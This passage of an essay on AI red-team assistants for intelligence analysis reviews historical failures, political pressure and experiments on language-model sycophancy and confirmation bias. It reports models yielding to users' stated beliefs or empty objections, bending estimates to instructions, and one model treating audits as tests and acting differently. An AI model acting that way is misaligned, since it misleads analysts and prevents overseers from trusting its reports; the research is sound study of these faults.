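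Next, the assistant would build the best rival case from the same evidence. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives the instructions for a model that played devil's advocate while a group chose among applicants. The model had to identify the group's current favourite, select a rival, and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts. An intelligence version would need a higher word limit, but it must keep the ban on invention, because a fabricated report in a persuasive dissent could lead analysts into a new error.

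According to the practitioner's guide, a different model, or one with very different instructions, is likely to offer a stronger challenge than a model reviewing its own work, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. The guide also says that models portray adversaries as more reasonable and restrained than they may be. This would have been a serious fault in 1973, because American analysts were already dismissing an attack as irrational.

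Finally, the assistant would state what analysts should observe if the prevailing hypothesis were wrong. If the tubes were for rockets, a factory should have been using up similar ones. The Department of Energy reported in May 2001 that Iraq's stock of these had fallen from 160,000 in 1989 to 66,737 in 1996. If the tubes were for centrifuges, Iraq should also have been buying other parts for tens of thousands of machines, and in April 2001 the department had seen no such purchases. It also thought that the haggling over price and the quotes from many suppliers looked more like an ordinary military order than a secret weapons programme. Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines later worried even the Department of Energy, so the predictions would not all have favoured rockets. But collectors would have known from them what to look for next.

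### Testing the claim about Iraq

Woolley and McConnell write that a Chief Skeptic using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have "systematically dismantled" the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The skeptic would have made policymakers consider that Saddam was bluffing, which Woolley and McConnell think explained the lack of concrete evidence far better.

Heuer's own rules do not support so strong a claim. He tells analysts to keep a hypothesis until they have evidence against it, and his main example is deception, because a well-planned deception should leave little evidence. He applies this to India's nuclear tests of 1998, which surprised American analysts who had seen no sign of preparations. Under the same rule, analysts would have kept "Iraq has the weapons and is hiding them" in the matrix beside "Iraq is bluffing". Both hypotheses predicted that searches would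 find little. Few people had considered a bluff, so analysts who filled in the matrix honestly would have raised its probability from almost nothing, but they would not have found it clearly the most likely hypothesis.

An assistant also could not have found a document that settled the matter. The WMD Commission reports that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy his stocks. It adds that doubts would have remained even if the agencies had recruited one of these advisers.

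What the assistant could have known varied with the evidence. It could have known enough about the tubes, since the Senate committee concluded that the information available before the war pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. On biological weapons, it could have shown how much depended on Curveball, though not that he was lying, and flagged that analysts were still using another source whom the DIA had declared a fabricator. The documents on uranium from Niger reached the American agencies in October 2002, after the estimate, and CIA analysts made no effort to obtain copies. Checking the dates in them against a calendar would have revealed at least one error. On chemical weapons, the assistant could have pointed to little beyond the weakness of the evidence.

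A harder problem is what information the assistant would have been given, and the CIA unintentionally tested this with people. On 16 September 2002 it gave outside contractors its data and analysis on the tubes, including the National Ground Intelligence Center's opinion. The contractors did not discuss the data with any other agency. A day later they reported that the tubes were consistent with centrifuges and, although the dimensions were "possibly" suitable for rockets, seemed inconsistent with rocket casings. They repeated the CIA's conclusion even though they were quick, technically knowledgeable and from outside the office, which are much the same qualities that people hope for in a red-team assistant.

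The illustrative matrix shows why the file matters. Suppose an assistant treats the centre's view that a rocket use was "highly unlikely" as expert evidence that is five times as likely if the tubes were for centrifuges. If the matrix omits the matching dimensions, this opinion raises the odds of centrifuges from 4:1 to 20:1 (95 per cent). If the matrix includes them, the opinion raises the probability from 29 per cent to 67 per cent. The assistant would have reason to discard the opinion and return to 29 per cent only if it traced the opinion to its basis and found that the centre had compared the tubes with the wrong rockets.

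That search would have been limited to the papers the assistant could read. The CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002, but sent most of them only to senior policymakers, so analysts in other agencies could not read them. An assistant at the Department of Energy could not have criticised a paper it never received, and one at the CIA would have needed the department's detailed study of August 2001. The CIA published its first assessment of the tubes on 10 April 2001, and the department published a contrary one the next day. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September 2002. An assistant with access to both papers could have told him about it seventeen months earlier.

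## The view that the fault lies in sources, institutions and politics

Some scholars and former officials think the worst intelligence failures have little to do with how well analysts reason. They argue that the decisive facts are often out of reach, that institutions weaken every reform, and that leaders choose which assessments to hear. If this view is right, an assistant will change little, whether it agrees or disagrees with analysts. For example, the United States might still have invaded Iraq even if an assistant had told George Tenet about the dispute over the aluminium tubes in 2001.

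### Why every remedy has a cost

The political scientist Richard Betts made the classic case for this view in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), subtitled "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable". He argued that no reorganisation can remove the ambiguity of evidence, and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He considered the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and new incentives for analysts, and concluded that some take more time than leaders have and others create new problems while solving old ones.

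False alarms are the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose a service faces 200 crises, of which 10 end in war. At first it warns of 6 of the wars and raises 19 false alarms, so about one alarm in four is right. If it then starts warning on weaker evidence, it might catch 9 of the wars but raise 57 false alarms, so that only about one alarm in seven is right. Leaders who have repeatedly mobilised for nothing may ignore the next alarm.

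Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility by wrongly predicting an attack in May 1973. He complained afterward that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, according to a colleague's account that Betts cites. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm, because an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may call off the attack.

A red-team assistant would have the same problem. It can easily produce a competent objection to every paper, and an analyst who has read 200 such objections, few of which mattered, will probably skim the next. Betts expected reforms to atrophy, and routine dissent is easy to treat as a formality. A later section examines how assigned dissent has worked among people.

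Remedies can also contradict each other. A Senate committee blamed the failure to foresee the 1974 Cyprus crisis partly on officials who preferred the latest raw reports to finished assessments. In October 1973, officials had made roughly the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because analysts had concluded in finished assessments that war was unlikely. An assistant set to favour finished assessments might have helped in 1974 but would have done harm in 1973.

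Sharing information involves a similar conflict. A review of Betts's later book by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2007) notes that the main demand after September 11 was for agencies to share more. A decade earlier, after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Russian spy, overseers had wanted tighter limits on sharing. An assistant that could search every agency's files would have more information to compare, but it would also be extremely valuable to a spy like Ames.

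Reorganisation has a mixed record too. Reformers proposed that Israel create a central evaluation unit, strengthen the foreign ministry's research department and give civilian intelligence more independence. Betts pointed out that the United States already had a counterpart to each of these in 1973, and its agencies still made the same misjudgement.

### When the truth is implausible

Jervis argues that no available evidence clearly supported the truth about Iraq. He thinks that if someone had presented the post-war findings before the war, officials would have praised that person's imagination but not believed the findings. One finding was that Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. An assistant could have invented that explanation, along with many others equally strange, but analysts would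 have had no evidence in the files for choosing among them. Jervis adds, following Betts, that more imaginative analysts may do better in bizarre cases but will be wrong more often in ordinary ones.

He also doubts that careful reading explains why INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, was right to reject the reports about uranium from Niger. Its analysts were right because they already believed that Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was bound to be caught. An assistant that only read the reports more thoroughly might not have reached their conclusion.

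This argument is much weaker for the aluminium tubes, where the evidence was available, and for the 1973 war. Jervis himself says that Sadat's reasons for a limited war would have been difficult but not impossible to understand, and Roger Merrick's memorandum had explained them.

### Leaders who have already decided

The political version of the argument begins with dissent within the intelligence agencies in 2002. INR and the Department of Energy recorded objections in the estimate, and the agencies also contradicted other parts of the administration's case for war. They denied that Saddam was collaborating with al-Qaeda, despite repeated challenges from officials, and warned that the aftermath of an invasion would be difficult. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), writes that if President Bush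 had read the agencies' report, he would have seen the case for invasion "stood on its head". The agencies thought Saddam unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, or to give them to terrorists, unless the United States invaded Iraq.

Jervis concludes that nothing the agencies could reasonably have told Bush would have changed his basic decision. He largely accepts the official findings that pressure did not produce the 2002 estimate, but he suspects that pressure mattered afterwards, when inspectors found nothing and the agencies did not reassess their judgements. When an officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, his superior answered that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said".

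Jervis thinks such conflicts are normal. Leaders need confidence and public support, and good intelligence often gives them doubts. Intelligence has the most influence in the usually short time between leaders noticing a problem and making up their minds. In 1944, shortly before Allied troops were to parachute into the Dutch city of Arnhem, codebreakers discovered that the German forces nearby were larger and better trained than expected. Jervis thinks the commanders would have rejected the plan if they had known this earlier, but by then they were too committed to cancel it.

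Officials may also stop sending unwelcome assessments. Once the CIA's director, Richard Helms, realised that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger had decided to invade Cambodia, he held back pessimistic papers about the invasion that turned out to be accurate.

### Curlee's account of the second Trump administration

In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes much harsher pressure. Julia Curlee is a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump. In January 2025 she passed on a White House request for the National Intelligence Council to assess whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. The request's wording closely matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798. The council concluded that the government had not directed the gang. Curlee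 writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and that Gabbard removed him when he refused.

Curlee describes this as part of a campaign. The president revoked the security clearances of 51 former officers on his first day, and Gabbard revoked 37 more in August 2025. The CIA retracted 19 finished products on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health. The administration also referred John Brennan, a former CIA director, for criminal investigation over the 2016 assessment of Russian interference. Curlee thinks analysts have learned from this to keep quiet without being ordered to.

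The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the "weaponization" of intelligence. Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that the 19 products did not meet standards of objectivity. Gabbard accused the 37 people of politicising intelligence, but one of them, Hannah (2026), writes in *Purged by Tweet* that he never received a specific allegation. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment found real problems, but argues that a legitimate review did not require a criminal investigation or the loss of people's livelihoods.

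Curlee is a first-hand witness to the Venezuela request and an open critic of the administration. She names no serving analyst who changed a judgement out of fear, but analysts who do this rarely say so. Some indirect evidence comes from Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), which relays a report in The Atlantic that an internal survey found significantly more CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis. The agency has not published the survey, and employees can worry about pressure without giving in to it.

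Curlee also suggests that the White House had shut out or punished its analysts, and that this is why it seemed surprised when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The press accounts discussed earlier suggest instead that officials warned leaders, who discounted the warning. In either case, a better-argued warning would probably have made little difference.

In June 2026 Gabbard's acting successor, Bill Pulte, removed about 50 staff within days, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that by October the new director, Jay Clayton, had made sweeping changes to undo Gabbard's and Pulte's work.

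### Who controls the assistant

A director who can replace staff within days could change an assistant's instructions even faster, and the changes might look like good practice. Kissinger once told Helms to remove a paragraph that correctly judged the Soviet Union highly unlikely to seek the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first. He said it was speculation about intentions, not "hard" intelligence. An assistant told to "report hard intelligence and avoid speculating about intentions" would leave such judgements out of every draft, and in 1973 it would have left out Merrick's explanation of why Sadat might fight.

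Congress addressed part of this problem in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the provision as banning intelligence officers from directing vendors to alter models to favour specific viewpoints. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes similar wording as a rule of construction, meaning only that nothing in the provision authorises such a direction. That would be weaker than a ban, because an official might claim the authority from another source. Even a full ban on directing vendors would not cover a manager who rewrites an assistant's instructions inside the agency, without the vendor.

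Choosing an assistant's documents gives someone as much influence as writing its instructions. If an agency removes a retracted paper from its archive, the assistant can no longer cite it, and analysts may not notice that it is missing. Selective release has a similar effect. Curlee writes that in July 2026 the White House published raw reports to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that China did not try to affect the result. One CIA note in the release had no date, originating office or description of its sources. An assistant given only those reports might agree with the president even if it reasoned carefully.

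A director could also bias the results by choosing which estimates the assistant reviews. Suppose a red-team assistant finds a serious flaw in four out of ten estimates, whatever they conclude. A director has ten estimates that support the government's policy and ten that contradict it, and submits only those that contradict it. Four unwelcome estimates go back for revision and no welcome ones do, even though the assistant is impartial. Jervis proposes checking past cases for this pattern, but notes that leaders may reasonably look harder at judgements they think are wrong. An agency could avoid the problem by having the assistant review every estimate.

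In the worst outcome, the assistant is tuned to give welcome answers. Pressuring people is slow and often public, and some refuse, as the council's acting chair did. But one line added to the assistant's shared instructions could change drafts in every office overnight, and few people outside would hear of it.

But an assistant could also make dissent harder to erase. It could log each objection with its date, the documents behind it and the analyst's reply. If it routinely checked every paper, its objections would also not single out any analyst as a troublemaker. Curlee wants Congress to require directors to send the intelligence committees written reasons whenever they recall or substantially revise a product, and to require that dissents be preserved. Logs would help with this if someone outside the director's control held a copy. The ombudsman who hears complaints of political bias could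 not currently do so, because the post is inside the director's office.

Such a log could also be used against analysts. Brennan's case shows that officials may face investigation over an assessment years later, and a full record of an analyst's questions and overruled objections would give a hostile investigator much more material. Analysts who knew this might stop asking the assistant awkward questions. Leaving their names and prompts out of the outside copy would protect them, but a later inquiry could not then tell whether they had asked leading questions. Unless agencies settle these rules in advance, they are more likely to end up with the adviser tuned to please, because a single administrator can create one, while an independent record requires the cooperation of people who might not want it.

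### Replies to the argument

Politics explains 2002 better than 1973. In 1973 Israel's leaders had no settled policy that a warning of war would have upset, and they relied on an estimate that left out most of the doubts. In both Israel and the United States, colleagues stopped some of the warnings. In Israel, a superior withheld Lieutenant Siman-Tov's argument. In Washington, the chairman of the agencies' warning committee was ready to raise the alarm in two successive weeks before the war. Jack Davis, in the essay that Bruce reprinted, says that the chairman called in the CIA's Middle East experts each time and gave way because they had long specialised in the region, while he covered the whole world. An assistant with access to Merrick's memorandum could have given him a specific argument to put to them. The experts would have had to answer it, though he might still have deferred to them.

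Betts's argument shows that surprise will continue, but it does not rule out analysts becoming better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often events happen. According to FAS, he recommends incremental reform in his later book. Jervis compares intelligence to batting in baseball, where even good players fail often.

A small improvement in a probability estimate can change a decision. Suppose that, if an attack comes, having the reserves mobilised prevents losses twenty times as large as the cost of calling them up. The call-up is then worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 5 per cent. If an assistant's objections led analysts to raise their estimate from 3 to 10 per cent, they would still think war very unlikely, but the army should mobilise.

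Better analysis may also reach leaders before they commit themselves. Jervis thinks that if the agencies had seen in the mid-1990s that Saddam had postponed or abandoned his weapons programmes, Bush and his colleagues might have accepted that view when they took office.

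## Whether models give way to the hypothesis they are handed

Critics expect assistants to support whatever an office already believes, while advocates expect them to challenge it. Experiments on language models can partly settle this disagreement. In nearly all the experiments described here, the models gave way at least somewhat to the hypothesis they were given, but how much varied greatly with the wording and the model.

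Researchers have measured several faults. A model may adopt a belief the user has stated. It may drop a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. When it investigates a question itself, it may look only for evidence that would confirm its current hypothesis. An assistant can have one of these faults without the others. For example, an assistant that never yields to an objection might still run forty searches that all assume a troop movement is an exercise.

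### From approval ratings to agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

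Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this process affects a slight preference for agreement. In the usual design, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60 per cent of the time raters prefer the reply that agrees with it. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the agreeing reply scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

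Training then multiplies this advantage. In an idealised version, the probability that the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x* becomes

P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y))

where P₀ is the probability before this stage, r is the reward score and β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. If every agreeing reply scores 0.41 more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The table applies this to a hypothetical model that at first agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, and to one that agrees only 1 per cent of the time because it is almost sure the user is wrong.

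| β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

Raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time throughout, yet the model can end up agreeing almost every time. A model that starts out nearly certain of the truth changes much less. This is worrying for intelligence work, where even a well-informed model should often be uncertain.

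To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistake to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the model agreed more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward contains, so better ratings could also train models to defer less.

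Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, though they have not tested this. An agency would create this situation if it tuned its assistant on analysts' ratings of answers to their own questions.

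Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which allows a rough check on the theory. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models to approve personal choices such as a name for a cat. In OLMo 3.1 32B, one of the open models, stating that the user had already settled on an option raised agreement by 19 percentage points before the model was trained on preferred and rejected replies, and by 42 points afterward.

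### A premise without any flattery

A model could follow the user's hypothesis even if raters did not favour agreement. It has learned to continue text in a way that fits what came before, and a question such as "Why is Iraq hiding its centrifuge programme?" is more often followed by a list of motives than by doubts about whether the programme exists.

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, describe this as a mixture of unstated readings of the question. In simplified form,

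P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, reading) × P(reading | question)

Suppose the question about Iraq can be read as "list the motives" or as "assess whether there is a programme", and that the model expresses doubt about the programme 5 per cent of the time under the first reading and 60 per cent under the second. If a neutral wording makes the second reading 80 per cent likely, the model expresses doubt 49 per cent of the time. If a leading wording makes the second reading only 20 per cent likely, the model expresses doubt 16 per cent of the time. The model has the same information in both cases, and the user has expressed no wish for a particular answer.

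Kim and Torr tested three small open models on slanted versions of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. For instance, they replaced a question about whether the food additive MSG is harmful with one about which of its health risks scientists had proved. With negatively slanted wording, accuracy fell from 64 to 52 per cent for Mistral 7B, from 49 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 21 per cent for Phi-3 Mini. Llama answered only 4 per cent of the questions correctly under all three wordings (neutral, positive and negative).

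The paper describes comparable declines on two general question sets, MMLU and BoolQ, but the accuracies in its table differ by less than two points on those sets. The effect may therefore be strongest on questions with a tempting wrong answer, which are also the questions a whole office is most likely to get wrong together.

### Deferring to a stated belief

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) ran the largest of these tests on questions with a known answer, in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, first alone and then with a correct or incorrect opinion attached. They worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model did better with correct opinions and worse with incorrect ones. Larger models gave up correct answers less often.

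The most damaging wording presented the wrong answer as a shared view ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?") and cut average accuracy by 29 points, to 28 per cent. That figure probably overstates the danger from an office's prevailing hypothesis, which this wording closely resembles. The prompt asks what "we" think just after stating it, so a model that repeats X has answered the literal question. When the prompt ended by asking what "you" think, the drop was still serious, but no larger than the 16 points caused by attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert.

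How sure the user sounded also mattered. The user's claimed expertise and a warning that the user would evaluate the response made little difference. Changing the wording of either moved average accuracy by no more than two points. A senior analyst's rank may therefore influence a model less than it influences a junior colleague, although the model would still respond to the analyst's opinion.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded all the responses, including their own, from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement. Responses to questions scored close to zero, and responses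 to statements scored between three and four points higher (24% of the scale). Scores rose further when the user wrote "I believe", and were highest for "I am convinced".

The 24-point gap is in graded tone and agreement, so it does not mean that models gave 24 per cent more wrong answers. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a plain question contains no claim for the model to agree with too much. The differences between mild and confident statements do not have this problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary lists other limits, including artificial prompts and single exchanges.

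Phrasing a hypothesis as a question is not enough to prevent deference if the user has already revealed a preference. Parikh asked models questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?", with and without the user first writing "I've settled on Luna". Stating the preference made 105 of 106 models say yes more often, by 24 percentage points on average. The models included releases up to October 2026, so recent training has not removed this kind of deference. But Parikh's questions were about taste or personal circumstance, where going along with the user does less harm than it would in an assessment of a foreign army.

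### When the instruction contains the conclusion

An analyst may ask for help making a case without ever stating a belief. *Intelligence Without Integrity*, by Ryan Allen and Aticus Peterson, tested this on a task much closer to analysis than a quiz. They invented five years of price records for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, and designed the data so that the mergers had raised prices by about 4 per cent on average by the end of the period. To find this effect, a model had to write and run statistical code, allow for delays, and notice that only three of six departments were affected.

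Fourteen models received the same data on hospital mergers with one of three instructions: to determine how the mergers affected prices, to show that prices rose, or to show that they did not. A second dataset relabelled the hospitals as shops. The experiment produced 2,160 responses across both datasets.

The most accurate models were often the most easily swayed by instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did well under the neutral instruction, but their estimates shrank sharply when they were told to show no increase. Across the fourteen models, newer releases tended to be both more accurate and more compliant. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable analyst sees more defensible ways to treat the data, which gives it more ways to reach the desired result. A weaker model may have only one method and apply it whatever result the user wants.

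Allen and Peterson's stability score uses only the instruction to show no increase. It divides the fall in the estimate by the neutral estimate, so a model that went from a neutral estimate of 4 per cent to 1 per cent would count as 75 per cent compliant. The trade-off is based on fourteen models from four companies and might not hold for the next generation. The models' behaviour can also be defended, since "show that prices did not rise" can reasonably be read as a request for advocacy. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings tactfully without changing the estimates. Their reply is convincing for an analytic assistant, because the reader of a finished paper sees the estimate but not the instruction.

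This result seems to conflict with the finding of Seo and colleagues that larger models resist wrong opinions better. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A larger model is more likely to have learned a fact and keep its answer, but that helps less when the answer depends on a chain of judgement calls. Intelligence analysis is more like the task in the hospital data.

### Yielding to an objection

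*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested empty objections separately from useful ones. Four small open models answered questions about misconceptions, obscure facts, disputed claims and arithmetic. When a model was right, the researchers replied that they thought the answer was something else and asked, "Are you sure?" When it was wrong, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer.

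| Model | Correct answers dropped after an empty objection | Wrong answers corrected after evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% |

Both Llama models were more likely to abandon a right answer for no reason than to correct a wrong one for a good reason. An objection is weak evidence of a mistake, since people who object are sometimes right, but it cannot justify changing answers this often. These results are averages, and the rates varied widely between tasks. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 91 per cent of its correct answers about disputed claims, while Qwen3-8B dropped 4 per cent of its correct answers in arithmetic.

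These models are far smaller than the assistants that agencies now use, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The comparison still shows that a low rate of yielding is desirable only if the model keeps responding to evidence.

### Looking only for confirmation

In the experiments described above, the user supplied the hypothesis. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how models test their own hypotheses, using a version of the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths gave to people. In this version, the model alternates between guessing the hidden rule and proposing three new numbers to test, for up to 45 rounds.

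Suppose the first numbers are −9, 55 and −71, and the model guesses that all the numbers must be odd. It could test 3, 9 and 5, which fit the guess, or 2, 8 and 4, which don't. If the real rule is that the middle number must be the largest, both tests get a "yes", which seems to confirm the guess if the model tested the odd numbers but disproves it if the model tested the even ones.

The study ran eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of eleven set-ups. In all eleven, the models proposed more tests that fitted their guess than tests that did not, and the ratio of non-fitting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and set-ups with more non-fitting tests generally succeeded more often.

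Longer reasoning did not correct the habit. When the researchers switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so the improvement evidently came from something else. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge an old objection to this kind of puzzle, that testing examples that fit a guess is a sound strategy when the true rule is narrower than the guess. The rules here were mostly broad, which made confirmation look worse than it would in some real investigations.

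In intelligence analysis, the equivalent of a breaking test is a search for something that should not exist if the prevailing hypothesis is right. An assistant working from the hypothesis that military activity is only an exercise can find many reports of exercises. Searching for blood deliveries to field hospitals is more informative, because an exercise should not involve them.

### What reduces the effect

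The simplest remedy is to remove the user's opinion from the prompt. Dubois and colleagues compared several ways of handling a user's statement and estimated the remaining sycophancy on a statistical scale where lower is better. The estimate was 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 when the model was told not to be sycophantic. It fell to 0.16 when the model reworded the statement as a question before answering, and to −0.55 when a separate model did the rewording. The last method probably worked best because the answering model never saw the user's statement. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

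An agency could build such a rewording step into its assistant, so that analysts would not have to recognise their own leading questions. The rewording model would then have to detect the premise itself. "I am convinced this is an exercise" is easy to turn into a neutral question, but "How does this exercise compare with last year's?" is already a question, and a careless rewording would keep the assumption that the activity is an exercise.

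Instructions can also improve how a model searches. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two from psychology. One tells the model to pick a feature of its last test and try the opposite. The other asks it to find two complementary rules at once, so that a "no" is as informative as a "yes". These are the average success rates across their models:

| Instruction | With reasoning (six models) | Without reasoning (five models) |
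|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Try the opposite | 55% | 25% |
| Find two rules | 57% | 13% |

The instructions clearly helped models that reason before answering. Without reasoning, the demand for two rules seems to have been a burden.

Developers can also change the model itself. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that larger versions of Google's PaLM models were more sycophantic, and that the models would agree with a user's incorrect sums even when they could otherwise identify them as wrong. Extra training on artificial examples reduced this, and worked best when the researchers left out claims that the model could not already identify as true or false. That is a problem for intelligence analysis, where the most important claims often cannot yet be verified.

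Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own puzzle transcripts from the "try the opposite" condition, and the improvement carried over to hard competition mathematics questions. With up to five chances to correct a wrong answer, the retrained model solved 60 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent before. The larger Qwen3-32B improved from 73 to 80 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

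Kim and Torr found a direction in the model's activations that separated differently slanted versions of a question. While the model answered, they pushed its activations along that direction by different amounts and blended the resulting outputs. Mistral's accuracy on negatively slanted TruthfulQA questions rose from 52 to 79 per cent, above the 64 per cent it scored on neutral questions without the method. Having several copies of the same model debate the question lowered accuracy. Kim and Torr's method requires access to the model's internals, so an agency could use it on an open model but not on one it reaches only through a supplier's service.

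Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. They prove that this is the smallest correction that works, but they have not tested it. The correction also requires detecting when the user is wrong, which is again a problem for claims that can't be verified.

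### Whether the correction overshoots

Training a model to resist its user's objections might also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma and colleagues found this in several of their models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its position on disputed claims, it yielded to empty objections 33 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes in response to evidence 49 to 54 points less often. The same internal components appear to drive both behaviours, which may be why training against one weakens the other.

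Training on both goals together did better, reducing yielding by 26 points on the same questions and slightly improving the response to evidence. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, joint training failed to improve both. Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least to begin with, became more likely to yield when the researchers trained it only to stand firm.

Parikh found signs of overcorrection in commercial models. Older models agreed slightly more with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question, while newer ones agreed much less. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the same models gave way when the user stated a preference plainly, which suggests that they had not become more independent. GPT-5.6-Luna was 28 points less likely to agree after "right?" and 48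 points more likely after "I've settled on it". Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement in 103 of 106 models, by 27 points on average. Some of that increase is reasonable, since saying that Luna might be better is a weaker claim than saying that it is.

The newer models therefore seem to resist a particular wording more than they resist pressure. Even that resistance almost disappeared on average when the neutral question used for comparison named both options. Parikh also could not distinguish disagreement from a refusal to choose, so the negative figures do not prove that models had begun to contradict users automatically.

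Developers report their own measurements in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. These results need some caution because recent models often recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The paper criticises the company for not estimating how this changed the model's behaviour. A model might therefore defer to an analyst more readily than it did in testing.

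Overshoot would be especially damaging in a red-team assistant, because analysts would be right to take little notice of its objections. Suppose that one assessment in ten is wrong, and that the assistant objects to 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. An assessment it objects to then has a 31 per cent chance of being wrong, which is worth an analyst's time. If retraining makes it object to 95 per cent of the wrong assessments and 80 per cent of the sound ones, it catches more errors, but an assessment it objects to now has only a 12 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 per cent for assessments overall.

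### How far the tests resemble an intelligence file

In most of these experiments, the user states the hypothesis, usually in one sentence. In an intelligence office, the analyst may ask a neutral question while the prevailing hypothesis appears in the documents, for example in last month's assessment, a folder title, or a collector's comment on a raw report. Rewording the question would not remove it from them.

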